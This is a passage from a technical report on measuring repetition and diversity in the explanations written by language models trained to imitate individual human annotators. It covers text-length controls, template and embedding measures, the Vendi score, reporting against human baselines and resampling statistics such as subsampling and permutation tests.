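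Another approach is to cut every output to the same length. *SPA* discards rewritings of fewer than 100 words, cuts the rest to 100, and compares 105 of them per source article for each method. This works well for long texts but badly for annotators' short explanations. A 100-word minimum would remove almost every VariErr explanation, and even a four-word minimum would remove all of set A.

Cutting every explanation to the length of the shortest keeps them all in the comparison but can distort them. The shortest in the two sets has two words, so all six sentences in set B would become "Q1 asks". Set B's unique-output ratio would drop from 1 to 1/6, below set A's 2/6. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses this method as a crude control and also notes that adding a new model can mean recalculating every earlier score.

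For annotator models, it is better to keep the explanations whole and equalise the total amount of text in each sample. One can draw explanations at random until each sample contains, say, 500 words, calculate the score, and average over many draws. Measures that need equal numbers of outputs, such as the unique-output ratio, should still use all 100 explanations. Every score should be reported with the average explanation length, because length is part of an annotator's style.

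#### Length-adjusted distinct-*n*

Expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD, changes the formula instead of the text. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) divides the number of different words, *N*, by the number one would expect from random drawing. As *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, for a text of *C* words and a vocabulary of *V* words,

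$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The denominator of EAD is the expected number of different words if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely at each draw. A higher score means more diversity. In tests on samples of 2,000 responses from several collections of dialogue, ordinary distinct fell steadily as the responses got longer, while EAD stayed roughly constant.

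EAD's adjustment may have almost no effect at the scale of annotator explanations. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 100 explanations of 14 words each have 1,400 words in total and an expected 1,368 different ones, so EAD and ordinary distinct differ by only about 2%. A sample of 2,000 responses of 20 words each has 40,000 words and an expected 22,092 different ones, so EAD divides by a much smaller number than ordinary distinct does. Real explanations repeat words such as "the" and "context" far more than random drawing would. This repetition lowers ordinary distinct as the text gets longer, and EAD leaves most of that effect in place.

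The choice of *V* can also determine which set scores higher. With *V* = 30,000, EAD is 0.36 for set A and 0.32 for set B, almost the same as pooled TTR. With *V* = 22, the number of different words in the two sets together, it is 0.47 for A and 0.84 for B. EAD can also exceed 1, because a text of two or more words with no repeats always has more different words than random drawing would produce on average. For small samples, equalising the amount of text is simpler and easier to interpret.

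### Preparing short explanations for counting

Small choices in preparing the text affect the results more when explanations are only a few words long. CAPO's models write the label or score on one line and the explanation on the next. The counts should cover only the explanation, because including the first line would distort the results in two directions. The field names "Score" and "Explanation" would add repeated words to every output, while "Different topics" with a score of −5 and "Different topics" with a score of −4 would count as two unique outputs.

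Before looking for duplicates, one should also convert the text to lower case and remove extra spaces and final punctuation. If two of the four copies of "Different topics" in set A ended with a full stop, the raw unique-output ratio would rise from 2/6 to 3/6. Further changes can erase real differences. Reducing words to their stems would merge "topics" with "topic", and deleting common words such as "the" and "same" would reduce "The same topic" to "topic", which loses the contrast with "Different topics".

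Tokenisation, or splitting a text into words, also needs a stated rule. Chen and colleagues convert explanations to lower case and treat each unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as a word. An apostrophe therefore splits "doesn't" into "doesn" and "t". "It doesn't say and isn't clear" has six different words, but the rule produces eight tokens, two of which are "t", so the TTR falls from 1 to 0.88. An annotator who often uses contractions would seem slightly more repetitive than one who writes "does not". Keeping apostrophes inside words solves this problem. Applying the same rule to people and models does not fully solve it if the model uses contractions at a different rate.

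A one-word explanation such as "Irrelevant." has no two-word sequences, so the repetition rate would exclude the terse annotator's most characteristic answer. Adding an artificial marker at the start and end of each output gives "Irrelevant." two sequences, one with each marker. The markers also make shared openings and endings count. With them, the share of two-word sequences that occur in another output stays at 1.0 for set A and falls from 0.63 to 0.60 for set B.

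Each adapter needs its own scores, because pooling outputs can hide repetition in one adapter. Sets A and B together have a unique-output ratio of 8/12, or 0.67, which matches neither set's own ratio.

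## Detecting repeated templates and repeated meaning

Measures of word overlap can miss a sentence frame reused with new words, or one idea expressed in different ways. Comparing part-of-speech sequences helps to detect repeated frames, and comparing embeddings helps to detect repeated ideas. But explanations of different items usually differ in meaning even when the reasoning is the same, so embeddings can make a repetitive annotator model look varied.

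### The same frame with new words

Suppose a model writes these explanations for three different items:

- The context gives prices but omits dates.
- This premise describes crimes but ignores motives.
- That text identifies cities but excludes villages.

The sentences have the same structure, but the only word they share is "but". No two-word sequence occurs twice and every output is unique, so most of the word-based measures would detect no repetition.

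Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call a recurring structure of this kind a syntactic template. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program tags every word with its part of speech. Each sentence above becomes determiner, singular noun, verb, plural noun, conjunction, verb, plural noun.
2. The program lists every sequence of a fixed length, from four to eight tags. With a length of six, each sentence above contains two sequences, one starting at the first word and one at the second.
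3. It keeps the sequences that recur most often. Shaib and colleagues kept the 100 most common. Their software also requires a sequence to occur in more than two texts, according to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Both sequences above occur in three texts, so both are templates.
4. It calculates the template rate, which is the share of outputs that contain at least one template.

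If the model also wrote "We do not know who paid." and "Irrelevant.", neither would contain a template, and the template rate would be 3/5, or 0.6. Longer outputs have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divide the number of templates by the number of words. Here that gives 6/28, or 0.21.

The tags and sequence length used can change the template rate. Every explanation in set B follows the frame "Q1 asks about … whereas Q2 asks about …", but four use singular nouns and two use plural ones. The standard tags distinguish singular from plural, so with six-tag sequences only the four singular explanations contain a template. With four-tag sequences, all six do, because they all contain "whereas Q2 asks about". Set A, which consists of "Different topics" and "The same topic", has a template rate of 0 because its explanations have fewer than four tags. Evaluators therefore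 need the unique-output ratio as well.

Shaib and colleagues compared summaries of film reviews by nine models with summaries by people. Templates six tags long appeared in 46.4% of the human summaries and in 89.2% to 99.6% of the summaries by each model. For one of the models, OLMo-7B, changing the sampling settings hardly affected the rate, which stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. Longer summaries have more chances to contain a template, which explains some of the gap. GPT-4o's summaries contained a template more than twice as often as the human ones, but had almost the same number of templates per word (0.041 and 0.040).

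A high template rate can also be normal for a genre. In reviews of medical evidence, 83.3% of the human-written texts contained a template, and three of the nine models had lower rates. The R2 annotators who rely on formulas would probably have high rates too.

Templates may come from the base model rather than the annotator. About 75% of OLMo's templates were among the most common tag sequences in a sample of its original training data, compared with 34% of other sequences. If a CAPO model overuses a frame, looking for it in the annotator's explanations and in the SFT outputs would help show where it came from.

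Some matches only reflect common English grammar. Shaib and colleagues note that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same seven tags, but few readers would notice a shared template. To account for chance matches, *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares the grammar of 16 models' replies with the preceding turn and, as a baseline, with a turn from an unrelated conversation. The models' replies overlapped with the preceding turn more than human replies did, but did not show more "conditional reuse", which suggests that much of the overlap came from the models' general habits. For annotator models, a similar baseline would be the overlap between explanations by different people.

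### Compression as a quick check

File compression offers a faster but less specific test. A program such as gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the joined outputs}}{\text{size after compression}},$$

and a higher value means more repetition. Compressing the words mainly detects repeated wording, while compressing the part-of-speech tags detects repeated frames. A long list of sentences like the three about prices, crimes and cities would compress much better as tags than as words.

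*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the compression ratio for words correlated strongly with most other word-based scores on news summaries, but not with self-BLEU. The compression ratio for part-of-speech tags distinguished human from model-written summaries more often than any other score, though the differences were small. Human summaries averaged 52 words and had a tag ratio of 5.33, while GPT-4's averaged 55 words and had a tag ratio of 5.46.

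The main advantage of compression is speed. For about 50,000 instructions, the researchers estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours to compute. Speed hardly matters with 100 explanations per adapter, but the compression ratio is still easy to calculate at every checkpoint.

A compression ratio does not show what is repeated, or whether the repetition is within outputs or across them. It also tends to rise with the amount of text, so compared sets should contain equal amounts. Very small sets give unreliable ratios because every compressed file includes some fixed overhead. Exact duplicates can also dominate the ratio. When Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo only a start-of-text marker, the ratio for tags was 5.81 with ordinary sampling and 702.8 with greedy decoding, presumably because greedy decoding produced the same text every time.

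### The same idea in new phrasing

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form from diversity of content. In one of its examples, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, and the replies differ in wording but convey the same message. They include "Not much.", "It was pretty dull." and "Very little, it was uneventful."

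#### Embedding distance

The usual way to measure diversity of content is to compute an embedding **e** for each output and average the distances between all pairs. For *n* outputs,

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A higher *D* means more diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applied this measure to the Olmo 3 models, whose stories became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied.

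Mean distance becomes less informative as diversity increases. Suppose 100 explanations fall into equal groups, and explanations are identical within a group but unrelated across groups. The mean distance is 0.51 for two groups, 0.76 for four and 0.91 for ten. Going from four groups to ten more than doubles the number of different explanations but raises the mean distance by only 0.15.

#### The Vendi score

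Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, instead estimate the effective number of different outputs, which would be 2, 4 and 10 in these three cases. Their score starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of outputs. If λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>*n*</sub> are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate groups. For two outputs with similarity *s*, they are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2:

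| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the Vendi score equals the effective number of outputs based on exact matches. Set A then scores 1.9, as before. If similarity is computed from embeddings instead, near-paraphrases count as partly the same. The score then depends on the embedding model, so a score of 1.9 is not a literal count of ideas.

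*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, *q*, which is 1 in the formula above. Lower orders give rare outputs more weight. Suppose a model writes "Irrelevant." 90 times and ten other explanations once each, and all eleven texts are unrelated. The score is 3.8 at order 0.5, 1.7 at order 1 and 1.1 at infinite order. If the model stopped writing the ten rare explanations, all three scores would fall to 1, with the largest drop at order 0.5. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

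#### Contradiction-based diversity

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses an NLI model to compare every pair of outputs in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the diversity score, each entailment subtracts 1 and a neutral result adds nothing. A second version weights each contradiction or entailment by the NLI model's confidence.

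The four annotators' explanations of the newspaper-price item show how the score works. One annotator says the price is 5 or 6 cents and not $5, and another says it is $5. Their explanations contradict each other in both directions, which adds 2. A third says the context mentions how low the price may be but not how high, which entails the fourth's point that the maximum is missing. The fourth's explanation does not entail the third's, so this pair subtracts 1. If the NLI model labels every other comparison neutral, the total is 1.

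Contradiction is a less useful measure for a single annotator's model. Explanations that support the same label for the same item seldom contradict one another, even when they give different reasons. Explanations of different items are mostly neutral towards one another, so a model that always reasons the same way and one that reasons in many ways could both score close to 0. Contradictions can also be a sign of incoherence. In the Olmo 3 study, one model's answers about contested values often contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether it was expressing different viewpoints or being incoherent.

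Entailments may be more informative than contradictions. In Stasaski and Hearst's tests, the number of entailments correlated at −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, compared with 0.46 for the number of contradictions. Counting entailments among several explanations of one item could therefore show when a model keeps restating the same reason.

### When different items hide one reasoning pattern

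A model's explanations for 100 items mention 100 different situations, and embeddings capture those differences along with the model's habits. Suppose a model always reasons in the same way, and this habit accounts for a tenth of each embedding's squared length. The rest reflects the items, which are unrelated to each other. Any two explanations then have a similarity of 0.1, so the mean distance is 0.9 and the Vendi score is about 85 out of 100. The model appears highly diverse even though it has only one way of reasoning.

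One possible correction is to remove the input's direction from the embedding, as Chen and colleagues do in the content-reduced embedding they developed for recognising annotators. When measuring diversity, it would be better to embed the explanation without its label, since differences between labels would otherwise count as variety in the explanations.

This correction can remove too little, because an explanation often contains details that do not point in the same direction as the input, such as the specific fact that is missing. Suppose the input accounts for 40% of the squared length, these details for another 40%, and the model's fixed habit for the remaining 20%. Removing the input's direction then lowers the mean distance only from 0.8 to 0.67, whereas the distance would be 0 if only the habit remained.

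The correction can also remove too much. Some annotators habitually repeat the premise or hypothesis, and the correction removes some of the evidence of this habit along with the topic. If an explanation mostly restates the input, little of its embedding is left, and scaling the remainder back to length 1 magnifies small differences.

A human baseline avoids some of these problems. If the annotator and the model explain the same 100 items, the items contribute roughly equally to both scores, so a lower score for the model suggests narrowing. The difference may be small because the items account for most of both scores.

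A more sensitive test would use only pairs of explanations for different items, and compare the average similarity of pairs by the same writer with that of pairs by two different writers. Because the items always differ, any extra similarity between explanations by the same writer reflects that writer's habits. If this extra similarity is greater for the model than for the annotator, the model is probably exaggerating the annotator's habits. Chen and colleagues' test with shuffled annotator names applies similar logic to surface features.

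#### Comparing outputs for the same item

Another option is to sample several explanations for each item. This holds the topic constant, so differences between embeddings mostly reflect the reasons and wording. But it measures only per-input diversity, so it would not detect a model that reuses the same set of reasons on every item. It also has no direct human baseline, because each annotator explained each item only once.

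For each item, one could use the existing outputs to compare the distances between the explanations from the four annotators' models with the distances between the annotators' own explanations. This would show whether the models preserve the differences between annotators, but not whether each model repeats itself.

#### Labelling the reasoning

Diversity can also be measured without embeddings, by labelling the kind of variation that matters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label eight attributes of each generated story, such as its location, genre and narrative structure, and measured diversity as the average entropy of the labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) trained models to vary the genre, style, tone and named entities of their stories, and found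 that embedding distance also increased. Attribute-based and embedding-based measures therefore agree to some extent, at least for stories.

For explanations, the labels could be the eight kinds of reasoning in *LiTEx*. The wordy VariErr annotator points to missing information in 44% of explanations. If that annotator's model did so in 80% of its explanations, its reasoning would be much narrower than the annotator's, even if the explanations covered many topics. But the eight categories are coarse, the labelling model will make mistakes, and the labels do not detect repeated wording.

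### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures on sets of replies whose diversity they had controlled. Crowdworkers wrote five replies to the same prompt with content as different as possible, then chose one of them and rephrased it five times. A good measure should score the first set higher. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the intended level of diversity:

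| Measure | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-*n* | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word counts, and people did better than both. The confidence-weighted version of Stasaski and Hearst's score later reached 0.62 on the dialogue replies, close to the human result, but its lead over embeddings was within the margin of error.

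The order changed when Tevet and Berant varied diversity by raising the sampling temperature. Distinct-*n* then correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mainly changes the wording.

Khoriaty and colleagues point out that the low-diversity sets in the rephrasing test often paraphrase one specific, dramatic ending, which is harder for a language model to predict than a typical ending. This could distort scores that depend on predictability, including their own. On one part of Tevet and Berant's larger benchmark, Khoriaty and colleagues' score separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings.

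#### Results for explanations

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 measures on short sentences, including explanations. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse, and the researchers recorded how often each measure agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover sentences by three different models:

| Task | Self-BLEU, up to three words | Vendi score with embeddings, order 0.5 |
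|---|---|---|
| Sentences using given words, sensible | 67–74% | 72–80% |
| Sentences using given words, nonsensical or shuffled | 28–40% | 70–88% |
| Sentences relating two concepts | 59.7% | 67.2% |
| Explanations of why a statement makes no sense | 77.3% | 77.4% |

Embeddings clearly outperform self-BLEU overall, but much of their advantage comes from nonsensical and shuffled sentences, which self-BLEU scores as diverse. On explanations, the task closest to annotation, the two measures did equally well. Self-BLEU may be more useful for annotator models than its poor results on other tasks suggest, provided evaluators first exclude explanations that make no sense.

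GPT-4o is only an approximate substitute for human judges. It agreed with five human annotators 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs of sets. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between two sets, it picked the second 87% of the time, so it was asked to score each set instead.

#### The missing test across items

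All these tests concern diversity among outputs for the same input, but the main worry about annotator models is repetition across inputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares outputs for different inputs but includes no human judgements. Little is therefore known about how well any of these measures matches people's sense of repetition across inputs.

Tevet and Berant found that raters struggled with sets of more than ten replies and tended to give low diversity ratings to poor writing. To try to reduce this bias, they asked raters to rate the quality of one reply first, and then to ignore quality. Rating a whole set also worked better than rating the similarity of each pair. To test an annotator model, raters could therefore read ten of the annotator's explanations and ten of the model's for the same items, without knowing which were which, and judge which set was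 more repetitive.

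## Reporting diversity beside preference and recognisability scores

A model can have the same win rate, judge accuracy or classifier confidence whether or not it repeats itself, so diversity needs its own scores. The natural comparison is with the target annotator's own answers to the test items, but there is no established standard for making it. The procedure below combines practices and recommendations from several studies, and nobody appears to have tried it as a whole.

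### Why the existing scores cannot replace diversity measures

A win rate is an average of separate comparisons. In *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), for instance, a judge compares each generated answer with a reference answer. The value *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the generated answer wins on item *i*, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. Over *N* items, the win rate is

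$$\text{WR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i.$$

Suppose one model writes 100 different explanations and another writes "The context does not say." 100 times. If each wins on 70 items, both have a win rate of 70%, because the calculation doesn't involve comparing a model's outputs with each other.

Judge attribution has the same structure. A stock answer lowers judge accuracy on items where the target annotator wrote something quite different, but so does a wrong label or reason. Combining several judges and metrics doesn't help either. Jangra and colleagues found that such combinations identify style more reliably than single measures, but each judge or metric still compares individual texts.

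A group classifier does use many outputs at once, but it scales their averaged embedding to length 1 and so loses most of the information about variety. The discarded length is itself a measure of diversity. If a group contains *m* embeddings of length 1 and their average has length *L*, the mean distance between pairs (one minus their average cosine) is

$$D = \frac{m\,(1-L^2)}{m-1}.$$

For a group of 20, a length *L* of 0.5 corresponds to a mean distance *D* of 0.79, and a length of 0.7 to 0.54. Anyone who runs the classifier could record *L* before the scaling and compare the model's groups with the annotator's with little extra work. Each group must contain 20 different items, since a repeated item would raise *L* artificially. The embeddings in the CAPO experiments also include the label, so varied labels would raise *D* as well.

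In mathematics, a model's score for single answers can rise while its coverage falls. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, trained small models to match stronger ones on the small models' own outputs. On one set of competition problems, the share a model solved on a single attempt rose by 7.8 percentage points, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points.

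This can happen when training makes a model better at problems it already solves fairly often but removes its rare successes on others. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 40%, while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts drops from almost 100% to 50%. Ge and colleagues found such reversals in 22 of 32 combinations of teacher, benchmark and training data in mathematics, and in none of 32 in coding and factual questions. The score for a single answer therefore doesn't measure whether the model can still produce rarer answers. In an annotator model, those answers might contain the qualifications that a person adds only now and then.

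### A procedure for annotator models

1. Collect the target annotator's own explanations for the test items, without the labels or scores.
2. Generate one explanation per item with the SFT model and one with the preference-trained model. Do this once with greedy decoding and once by sampling at temperature 1.
3. Prepare all the texts in the same way and calculate the same diversity scores for the annotator and both models, using equal numbers of outputs and, where the score depends on it, equal amounts of text.
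4. For each annotator, report each model's score minus the human score, next to recognisability and average explanation length.
5. Sample several explanations per item from both models and measure per-input diversity.
6. Estimate the uncertainty of every difference without drawing any item twice.

The human baseline should come from the test items, not the annotator's training answers, because different items might call for different amounts of repetition.

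A human answer is more like one draw from what the annotator might have written than like the annotator's most probable answer, so the closest model equivalent is one sampled output per item. The greedy run is still worth reporting if users will receive greedy outputs.

#### Which scores to report

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends four scores that are not strongly correlated with one another: compression ratios for words and for parts of speech, self-BLEU, and the repetition of long word sequences across outputs. It developed this set on news summaries. Long sequences are of little use for an annotator who writes "Irrelevant.", so annotator models need a somewhat different set:

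| Score | Outputs to use | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-output ratio and effective number of outputs | One per item | Detecting whole explanations that recur |
| Repetition rate within each output, two-word sequences | One per item | Detecting loops and repeated words |
| Share of two-word sequences found in another output | One per item | Detecting stock phrases |
| Template rate | One per item | Detecting a sentence frame with changing words |
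| Self-BLEU, up to two words, and embedding distance | Several per item | Measuring variety in wording and meaning |

A report could list each annotator's ten most common openings and count how often the annotator, the SFT model and the preference-trained model use each one. This list would be easier to interpret than any of these scores, and it would also show which of the annotator's habits a model has exaggerated or dropped.

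For scores that depend on the amount of text, the smallest of the three word totals can serve as the common sample size. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each text's diversity score among those of other texts of the same length and reports the change in decile. Human explanations could serve as the comparison texts here, but with only about 2,000 per dataset, some lengths would have few examples. The report should also include the unadjusted scores, because if preference training makes explanations too short, the resulting repetition is a real fault that matching lengths could hide.

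#### Differences for each annotator

An average over annotators can hide a serious problem with one of them. In this invented example, the scores are unique-output ratios for 100 items:

| Annotator | Human | SFT | CAPO | CAPO minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.09 |
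| Average | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The terse annotator's CAPO model repeats itself far too much and the other models too little, but these differences cancel out, so on average the models match the annotators perfectly. The SFT column shows that preference training caused 0.19 of the terse model's 0.24 shortfall in diversity. Chen and colleagues average their main results over the four annotators, so those tables couldn't reveal such differences.

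#### Several samples for the same item

Some studies of preference training measure per-input diversity as well as win rates. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 25 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and reported a self-BLEU of 0.93 for ordinary DPO and 0.90 and 0.88 for two versions of its own method. But its win rates come from a different set of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also measured diversity on one set of prompts and win rates on others. For annotator models, using the same items for every score would be better, because readers could then see whether recognisability and diversity changed together.

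Drawing 16 samples for each of the 100 test items from each of the 16 CAPO adapters and their SFT versions would produce 51,200 short explanations. The same samples could be used to compute the across-input scores. The first sample for every item would form one set of 100 outputs, the second would form another, and so on. The spread of scores over the 16 sets would show how much the scores depend on random sampling.

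Each annotator usually explains an item only once, so the diversity of one person's explanations for the same input is unknown. We can therefore test whether the preference-trained model is narrower than the SFT model on each input, but not whether either is narrower than the person. Explanations of one item by four different annotators can't replace repeated explanations by one person, because they also include differences between people.

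A small repeat study could estimate the average distance between an annotator's answers to the same item. The VariErr annotators returned after at least a month to judge explanations, so asking annotators to explain about 50 items again seems feasible. Two answers per item are enough for the estimate, and two samples per item from each model would give a fair comparison. Annotators who remembered their first answers might repeat them, which would make people look less varied than they are.

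Human variation has some precedent as a target. *What Comes Next?* (2023) compared text generators with people and found that the generators varied more than people in open-ended tasks and less in more constrained ones. Explaining a given label is a fairly constrained task, so annotator models are perhaps more likely to vary too little than too much.

### Estimating uncertainty without artificial duplicates

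With only 100 test items, a diversity score may depend heavily on the choice of items. The usual way to estimate this dependence is the bootstrap, which redraws the items with replacement. Chen and colleagues used it for ImiScore, but it doesn't work for measures of repetition, because it can draw the same item several times and count that item's output as repeated.

Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items*, give the expected number of different items in *A* draws from *N*:

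$$\mathbb{E}[k] = N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{A}\right]$$

Suppose a model writes 100 different explanations, so its unique-output ratio is 1. A bootstrap resample draws 100 of these explanations with replacement and contains 63.4 distinct ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The bootstrap would therefore give ratios around 0.63 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes the correct value.

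The error doesn't cancel when comparing two models. Suppose a second model writes 50 different explanations and uses each twice, for a ratio of 0.50. Its average bootstrap value is 0.43, so the bootstrap difference between the models is only 0.20, while the true difference is 0.50. Self-BLEU has a similar problem, since about 63% of the outputs in a bootstrap sample have at least one artificial copy and would normally score 1. A true self-BLEU of 0.2 would become about 0.7.

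#### Removing duplicates

One remedy is to remove duplicates from each bootstrap sample. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) did this because its scoring method was sensitive to repeated mentions. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) resampled language models, kept one copy of each and called the results "robustness intervals" because the procedure is no longer a conventional bootstrap.

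For annotator models, the program would have to remove repeated items, not repeated texts. If a model wrote "Irrelevant." for 20 different items, deleting 19 copies would erase the repetition that the test should measure. Even correct removal leaves about 63 items per sample, and that number varies between samples, which also affects the unique-output ratio.

#### Subsampling

Drawing a fixed number of items without replacement avoids both problems. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, chose this method for rerunning AI data analysts on resampled data because duplicated records might change how the analysts behave. They show that, if the items are independent, a random subsample has the same distribution as a new dataset of that size. A bootstrap sample matches a new dataset only if it contains no duplicates. The chance of drawing no duplicates from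 100 items is 63% for 10 draws and about 1 in 10<sup>42</sup> for 100 draws.

For annotator models, one could draw 50 of the 100 test items, calculate the human, SFT and CAPO scores on those 50, record the differences and repeat this a few thousand times. For a score that behaves like an average, the standard error for all *n* items is approximately the standard deviation over subsamples of size *m*, multiplied by

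$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}.$$

When each subsample contains half the items, the standard deviation across subsamples needs no correction. With 80 of the 100 items in each, the subsamples overlap so much that the standard deviation has to be doubled. These corrections are only approximate for the unique-output ratio and self-BLEU, which aren't simple averages and also depend on the number of outputs.

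#### Paired permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether a difference between two models could easily have arisen by chance. For each item, the program swaps the two models' outputs with a probability of one half, without duplicating any items, then recalculates the diversity of both sets. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference to expect if it didn't matter which model wrote which output. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) notes that this tests the difference directly, whereas a paired bootstrap estimates the variance first.

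Suppose the SFT model writes six different explanations for six items, while the CAPO model writes the same one, different from all of these, six times. The SFT model then has 6 unique outputs and the CAPO model has 1. There are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways to swap the two models' outputs within items, and only swapping nothing or swapping everything gives a difference as large as 5 in either direction. The *p*-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03.

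The method works for scores that aren't averages over items. For example, *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* used a randomisation test for precision and F-score. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell's (2022) algorithm in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* gives exact results for certain scores and ran ten times as fast as 20,000 random swaps. It probably doesn't cover Self-BLEU, which compares every output with all the others, but random swaps are fast enough for 100 short explanations.

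Repeated training runs with different random seeds are needed to measure how much the results would change after retraining the adapters, because subsampling and permutation do not show this. Chen and colleagues report average training times per setting of 30 minutes for SFT and 50 minutes for CAPO on a single graphics processor, so several repeats should be feasible.

### Reading the results together

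The next table compares recognisability with the SFT model and diversity with the target annotator, except in the last row, where diversity is lower than that of the SFT model:

| Recognisability | Diversity | Likely interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Near the annotator's | The model has probably become more recognisable without becoming too repetitive | Whether it repeats the annotator's phrases, and on similar items |
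| Higher | Below the annotator's | The model probably exaggerates some of the annotator's habits | Whether the excess was already present after SFT |
| Higher | Above the annotator's | The model may have dropped a common habit in favour of rarer, more distinctive ones, or may be making more errors | Whether common phrases are missing and whether the explanations make sense |
| Unchanged | Lower than after SFT | Preference training has probably removed variety for no benefit | Whether recognisability was already close to its maximum |

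A report should describe a model's repetition as "near the annotator's" only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within a margin chosen in advance. The lack of a significant difference is not enough. Suppose an annotator opens 15 of 100 explanations with a certain phrase and the model opens 22 of 100 with it. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +18 percentage points, so the model might use the phrase slightly less often than the annotator or more than twice as often. Even if both counts were 15, the interval would be about ±10 points, so 100 items will often be too few for a single annotator.

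A model and an annotator can also have equal diversity scores but different habits. The annotator might write "Irrelevant." 15 times where the model writes "Not stated." 15 times, which gives the same unique-output ratio. The list of common openings would show this difference.

When a model's diversity falls below the human level, it needs to be compared with both the SFT model and the annotator. If the SFT model scores 0.50 for diversity, the CAPO model 0.60 and the annotator 0.70, the CAPO model is still too repetitive, but preference training has reduced the repetition. Without the SFT score, a reader might blame CAPO for the repetition that remains.

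The last row is hardest to interpret on R2, where ImiScore had little room to rise after SFT, so a small change doesn't prove that training had no effect on style. Judge accuracy is more useful here because it was much further from its maximum.

### Threshold, reported check or selection criterion

Diversity scores could be used as a pass mark, as information for readers, or to choose between models, and each use creates a different incentive.

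A fixed diversity threshold is the least suitable option. A minimum unique-output ratio of 0.8 might reject the R2 annotator who writes "Different topics", along with any accurate model of that person. A limit on the gap between model and annotator is fairer, but developers could still meet it without reducing repetition. Adding one word from the premise to a stock sentence makes almost every output unique, and raising the sampling temperature lowers word overlap at the risk of more mistakes. A model could also pass by matching the annotator's rate of repetition while repeating the wrong phrases.

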